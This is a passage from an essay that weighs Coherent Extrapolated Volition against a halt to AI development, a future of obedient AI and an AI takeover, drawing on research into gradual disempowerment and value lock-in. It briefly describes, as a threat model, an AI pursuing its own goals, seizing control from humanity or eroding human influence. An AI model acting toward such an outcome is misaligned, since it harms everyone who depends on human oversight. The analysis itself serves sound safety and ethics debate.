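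Cederborg proposes a narrower protection. The machine would ignore a wish about another person unless the wish expressed concern for that person's well-being or that person would approve of the machine's considering it. The machine would then ignore the fanatic's wish to punish heretics and the slaveholder's wish to keep his slaves. The builders would need to define "concern" carefully, since an inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls may be sincerely concerned about them.

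The rule also protects only the people whom the machine extrapolates. This excludes the minds that the 80 per cent want to create and torture, so the cruel rule could still pass. To prevent that, the builders would have to decide which other minds deserve protection, and Yudkowsky did not trust them to decide such things for everyone.

A full veto would be very hard to remove, because any one person could veto its removal. Yudkowsky wanted the first procedure to avoid this kind of permanent choice. The builders could make the veto expire after a century, but the 20 per cent would then depend on the goodwill of the majority again.

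## AI development in 2026 and the meaning of doing nothing

If people had decided not to build a CEV machine in 1750, they would have gone on trading, arguing and rebelling as before. In 2026 companies are building more and more capable AI, so deciding against CEV no longer leaves things as they are. At least three futures might follow. Governments might stop companies from developing more advanced AI, and people would go on changing mostly by themselves. Companies might keep selling AI that follows instructions, and people's values would develop under its influence. Or somebody might build an AI that pursues its own goals and takes control from humanity.

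CEV could easily do worse than a halt to AI development and far better than a takeover, so a critic who calls it worse than doing nothing has to say which future they mean by "doing nothing".

### A halt

Yudkowsky himself now campaigns for a halt. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called on governments to shut down all large training runs and the computer farms that carry them out. He also urged them to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI, and to lower the cap as training methods improve. An open letter in March 2023 had called for only a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

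In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, Yudkowsky said he would call the book a success if it helped bring about a treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death". The book's website offers *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and MIRI's governance researchers published a longer proposal that November. The following May, MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of that proposal repeated the warning that a superhuman AI built by present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe.

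The public may be more willing than governments to forgo building superintelligence. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that in the campaigners' polling, 64 per cent agreed with their statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. But campaigners' polls tend to favour the campaign's position, and MIRI's researchers admitted that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not yet exist.

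MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research until development could go ahead safely. People would keep the AI they already have, and millions would go on asking chatbots for advice, so even this future would differ from the history of 1750 or 1962.

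A halt is still the closest available option to unguided history, so the historical cases bear on it more directly than on the other two. If people corrected their views of slavery partly because slaves rebelled and campaigners organised, they could keep correcting one another in the same way after a halt. They would also still face the risk of nuclear war.

Robin Hanson has argued in recent years that cultures left to themselves now drift into harmful values. He says the world once had many small cultures, and famine, disease and war destroyed those whose customs worked badly. Today a few very large cultures share many of the same values, hardly any die out, and their customs change quickly, so bad changes can accumulate. His main example is the fall in birth rates.

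Hanson mostly uses "harmful" to mean that a custom makes a culture less able to last, which is different from the custom being wrong. The old process of selection also favoured peoples who were good at conquest, and it left slavery in place for thousands of years. His argument is a good reason to doubt that today's liberal societies would keep their values for centuries after a halt. But to show that CEV would do better, one must also show that people would reject the new values on reflection.

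In *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, William MacAskill raises a different worry about the default future, that humanity could survive but fall far short of the best future possible. He asks readers to imagine that humanity has about an 80 per cent chance of surviving, but that its future if it survives is only a tenth as good as the best possible. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the best. Making survival certain would raise it only to 10 per cent, while making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent. He thinks the default could fall this far short because a single moral mistake, for instance about how to treat digital minds, might lose most of the value of an otherwise excellent future.

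If MacAskill is right, a halt could save everyone and still lead to a poor future. But he is also unsure that people would converge on the right values after reflecting, and CEV depends on their doing so at least in part. His essays are therefore a reason to expect worse results from both a halt and CEV.

### AI that does as it is told

Companies today mostly sell AI that does what customers ask, within limits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could end in catastrophe even if no AI rebels.

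"Gradual Disempowerment" first asks why economies, governments and cultures give people even roughly what they want. Voting and boycotts are part of the answer, but the paper argues that it matters more that none of these systems can work without people. Businesses need workers, and for over a century about 60 per cent of American national output has gone to pay for labour. Workers spend their pay, so businesses make things people want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. Even a cruel ideology needs living followers, so one that ruined its own community tended to disappear with it.

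Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all of this work. Firms that keep their human staff lose business to firms that don't. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue as an early example. An ideology could spread from one AI to another while the people around it suffered. Citizens might ask the state to protect them by paying everybody an income, but they would then rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

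In the milder version of this future, people are richer than ever but have little say in what happens. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping this future.

This would change the comparison with CEV, because the best argument for ordinary history was that people without power could force the powerful to listen. The Jamaican rebels frightened Parliament, and the freed slaves could bargain over wages because planters needed their labour. If planters had owned machines that cut cane and put down rebellions, the slaves would have had almost nothing left but argument. A critic who favours ordinary history because conflict corrects people can't count this future as more of the same history.

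How bad disempowerment would be depends on whether people could recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and every realistic way of getting it back. A century of government by machines that voters could still dismiss would be more like one of history's bad periods. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about how people might lose influence, and it is less clear why they could never regain it, except that a state with automated police might not let them try.

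Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out resistance. He argues that they describe many processes that reinforce the loss of influence and none that would slow it, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people act on what they expect to happen. If customers believe a bank will fail, they take out their money and it does fail. Fear of AI might similarly cause strikes, new laws or violent conflict long before AI could do everyone's job.

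This is a fair criticism of a theory that mainly extends present trends, although Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the laws and opinions that might restrain them. Jedlička shows that events could unfold in many more ways than Kulveit and colleagues describe, but he doesn't show that those would be better. A violent struggle over AI might restore people's influence, or it might leave the winners with the only armed machines.

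Some direct evidence about individuals comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026). *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. It looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe problem, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, and a few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

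Users gave these worrying conversations better ratings than average, which matters because companies use ratings to train their models. Worrying conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of user who sends feedback may have changed. The researchers could usually measure only the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows what somebody did next. The study is evidence that a small share of people already hand over decisions that express their values, but not that institutions are slipping out of human control.

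### Could AI fix people's values in place?

Kulveit and colleagues are mostly concerned with power. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to people's beliefs when they learn from an AI that has learned from them. Tianyi Qiu also led the ProgressGym project.

Imagine 100 people and one AI, all trying to estimate some quantity. Each person has evidence of his own. The AI learns everyone's opinion and tells them its summary. A person takes the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes his opinion, so he counts his own evidence twice. He becomes more confident, the AI learns from his new confidence, and the process repeats.

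Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each person's opinion compared with its own, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's opinion compared with his own. If there are *n* people, Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain never to settle on the truth when

*n*λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Otherwise, it is certain to reach the truth eventually. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in.

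However, the result depends heavily on how the AI weighs a crowd's opinions. If it gives the 100 people's combined opinion the same weight as its own, λ₁ is 0.01 and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows. The people in their example also never talk to one another, and nobody checks the AI's claims.

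Their second piece of evidence is a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four subjects, such as whether a falling population is good for the young. Another copy played an expert but only summarised the others' views. On all four subjects, nearly all the simulated people ended up close to one extreme. But the researchers told them how far to trust the expert, and language models may be easier to persuade than people.

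Qiu and colleagues also studied about 838,000 real conversations between 167,000 users and ChatGPT models over a year. When the site switched to a newer version of a model, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages began to fall faster. Over the whole year, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and say they are not yet certain what caused the drops.

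A more recent experiment supports one part of the theory and counts against another. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Most of them first talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend anything or argue for any values. Even so, the people who had talked to a chatbot then gave personal goals such as success more weight relative to duties to others than the people who had read the text did. All three chatbots moved people in nearly the same direction.

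The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which they did without AI. Rahman and colleagues also did not find that people's values or advice had become more alike. One short conversation therefore seems to change what a person has in mind while deciding, but to leave their lasting values about the same. Nobody knows whether the effect would still fade if someone had such a conversation before every important decision for twenty years.

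An AI might also keep people as they are. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant learns a user's preferences once and serves them faithfully. The user comes to rely on it more, and its influence then holds him to the preferences he had when it learned them. Each user makes this mistake separately, without noticing that he has chosen anything, whereas an ancient Greek who built his present values into a machine would have made it once for everybody.

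How good a future with obedient AI would be therefore depends on how AI affects people. If people keep their power and the influence of chatbots mostly wears off, that future would resemble ordinary history and could turn out better than CEV for the same reasons. If Kulveit and colleagues or Qiu and colleagues are right, it would lack the corrections that made ordinary history a serious rival to CEV, and CEV would have to go badly wrong to do worse.

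### A takeover

In 2004 Yudkowsky expected that if careful builders did nothing, careless ones would eventually destroy everybody. The history test is very easy to pass if this is the future that CEV is compared with. Even a CEV that missed most of the moral progress of the next thousand years would be better than no people at all, unless it failed in a way that was worse than extinction.

This is not a reason to hurry to build CEV. A takeover happens because builders can't make an AI pursue the goal they intend, and CEV is an exceptionally hard goal to give an AI. Arbital calls it "a weird goal" and suggests that it might have to run on top of an AI that can already work out what its builders mean, which in turn would have to run on top of a system for learning goals. The article describes getting all this right the first time as improbable. Builders who tried it now would most likely cause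 the takeover they hoped to prevent.

If builders did have the skill, they could follow Arbital's advice and remove the danger with a simpler AI first. Doing nothing would then no longer lead to a takeover, the alternative that makes CEV look best. When the builders had to decide whether to use CEV, they would be comparing it with people carrying on by themselves.

### When the best future is not on offer

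Goetz's remark led first to the claim that CEV would have done worse than history, and then to the conclusion that people should give it up. That conclusion leaves out the fact that people can only choose among the options they have, just as a sick man deciding whether to have an operation cannot choose never to have been ill.

In an invented example, a lasting halt to AI development scores 80, CEV 70, a future of obedient AI 40 and a takeover 0. These scores assume the critic is right that people left to themselves would do better than CEV. Even so, if nobody can bring about a halt, CEV is the best of the three remaining futures.

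People don't choose futures directly, however. They choose what to attempt. Suppose a campaign for a halt succeeds with probability *p*, and that if it fails, obedient AI and a takeover are equally likely. The campaign is then worth

80*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 60*p*.

Suppose also that an attempt to build CEV now works with probability *q* and otherwise ends in a takeover, so it is worth 70*q*. If *q* is 10 per cent, the attempt is worth 7 and the campaign is better even if it is certain to fail. If *q* is 50 per cent, the campaign is better when its chance of success is above 25 per cent. If *q* is 90 per cent, that chance must be above about 72 per cent.

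The low value of *q* is reason enough not to attempt CEV today. Yudkowsky campaigns for a halt and advises against attempting CEV because he thinks nobody can achieve it, which doesn't require thinking it is a bad target. Someone who fully accepted the history test would give the same advice in 2026, so the test makes no difference to what anyone should do now.

A successful halt would make a difference. The coalition that MIRI proposes would hold AI back only until builders could go ahead safely, and they would then have a real choice between running CEV and letting people carry on without it. If the critic could show by then that people left to themselves do better than their own extrapolated volition, the builders should not run CEV.

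### Putting off the choice

Several people have proposed that humanity should remove the immediate danger and then take its time. Soares argued in 2022 that a small group of AI developers may have to stop people from destroying themselves, but that it should then leave the larger question of humanity's future to some process that allows for moral growth. In his view, the group should not impose on the future the moral opinions of a company, a country or even everyone now alive, just as the Romans should not have been able to impose theirs.

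Soares deliberately left CEV out of this argument because he finds that many people mistake it for another political faction. One commenter replied that the people who choose a process always shape it. Some procedures for letting values develop are much worse than others, and people can only pick a good one by using the values they already have. The commenter thought this was acceptable as long as nobody pretended the choice was neutral. This seems correct, and it also applies to a halt, because letting people carry on favours whatever spreads when they do.

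In a separate discussion of the Roman example, one person said that a Roman who fixed his values would be like a five-year-old choosing his career for life, and that the Roman would have changed his mind if he had thought further. Another answered that historical change isn't the same as reflection, since the descendants of a conquered people may come to hold the conquerors' values, whatever their ancestors would have concluded by thinking it through. For the same reason, a long wait doesn't guarantee much thought, because people might spend it fighting or converting one another by force.

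In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggests a more deliberate kind of waiting. Once humanity is safe from extinction, it would enter a "long reflection", in which people would work out what kind of future is best and avoid doing anything irreversible until they had. This might last for centuries. Soares would prefer a short reflection if that were enough, and he thinks copies of human minds running on computers might do most of the work quickly.

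Hanson objects that somebody would have to enforce the long reflection. Stopping every group on earth from making irreversible changes would require something like a world government, and its leaders might never agree that the reflection was over. He also thinks people learn by trying things and competing, which such a government would have to restrict. If he is right, the long reflection could become the kind of lock-in it was meant to prevent.

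His objection is weaker against a halt on advanced AI alone. Inspectors could limit the computing power used for training without controlling marriage, religion or trade, so people could still try new ways of living. But the halt would have to last as long as the danger did, and an agency with the power to search every large computer centre in the world might use that power for other purposes.

Waiting would also change CEV, since it extrapolates the volition of the people alive when it runs. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether researchers can still find human behaviour that AI has not influenced. If builders wait fifty years, nearly everyone whose volition they extrapolate will have grown up asking machines for advice. CEV is supposed to discount influences that people would reject if they understood them, but people who have taken a machine's advice since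 childhood might not reject its influence even then.
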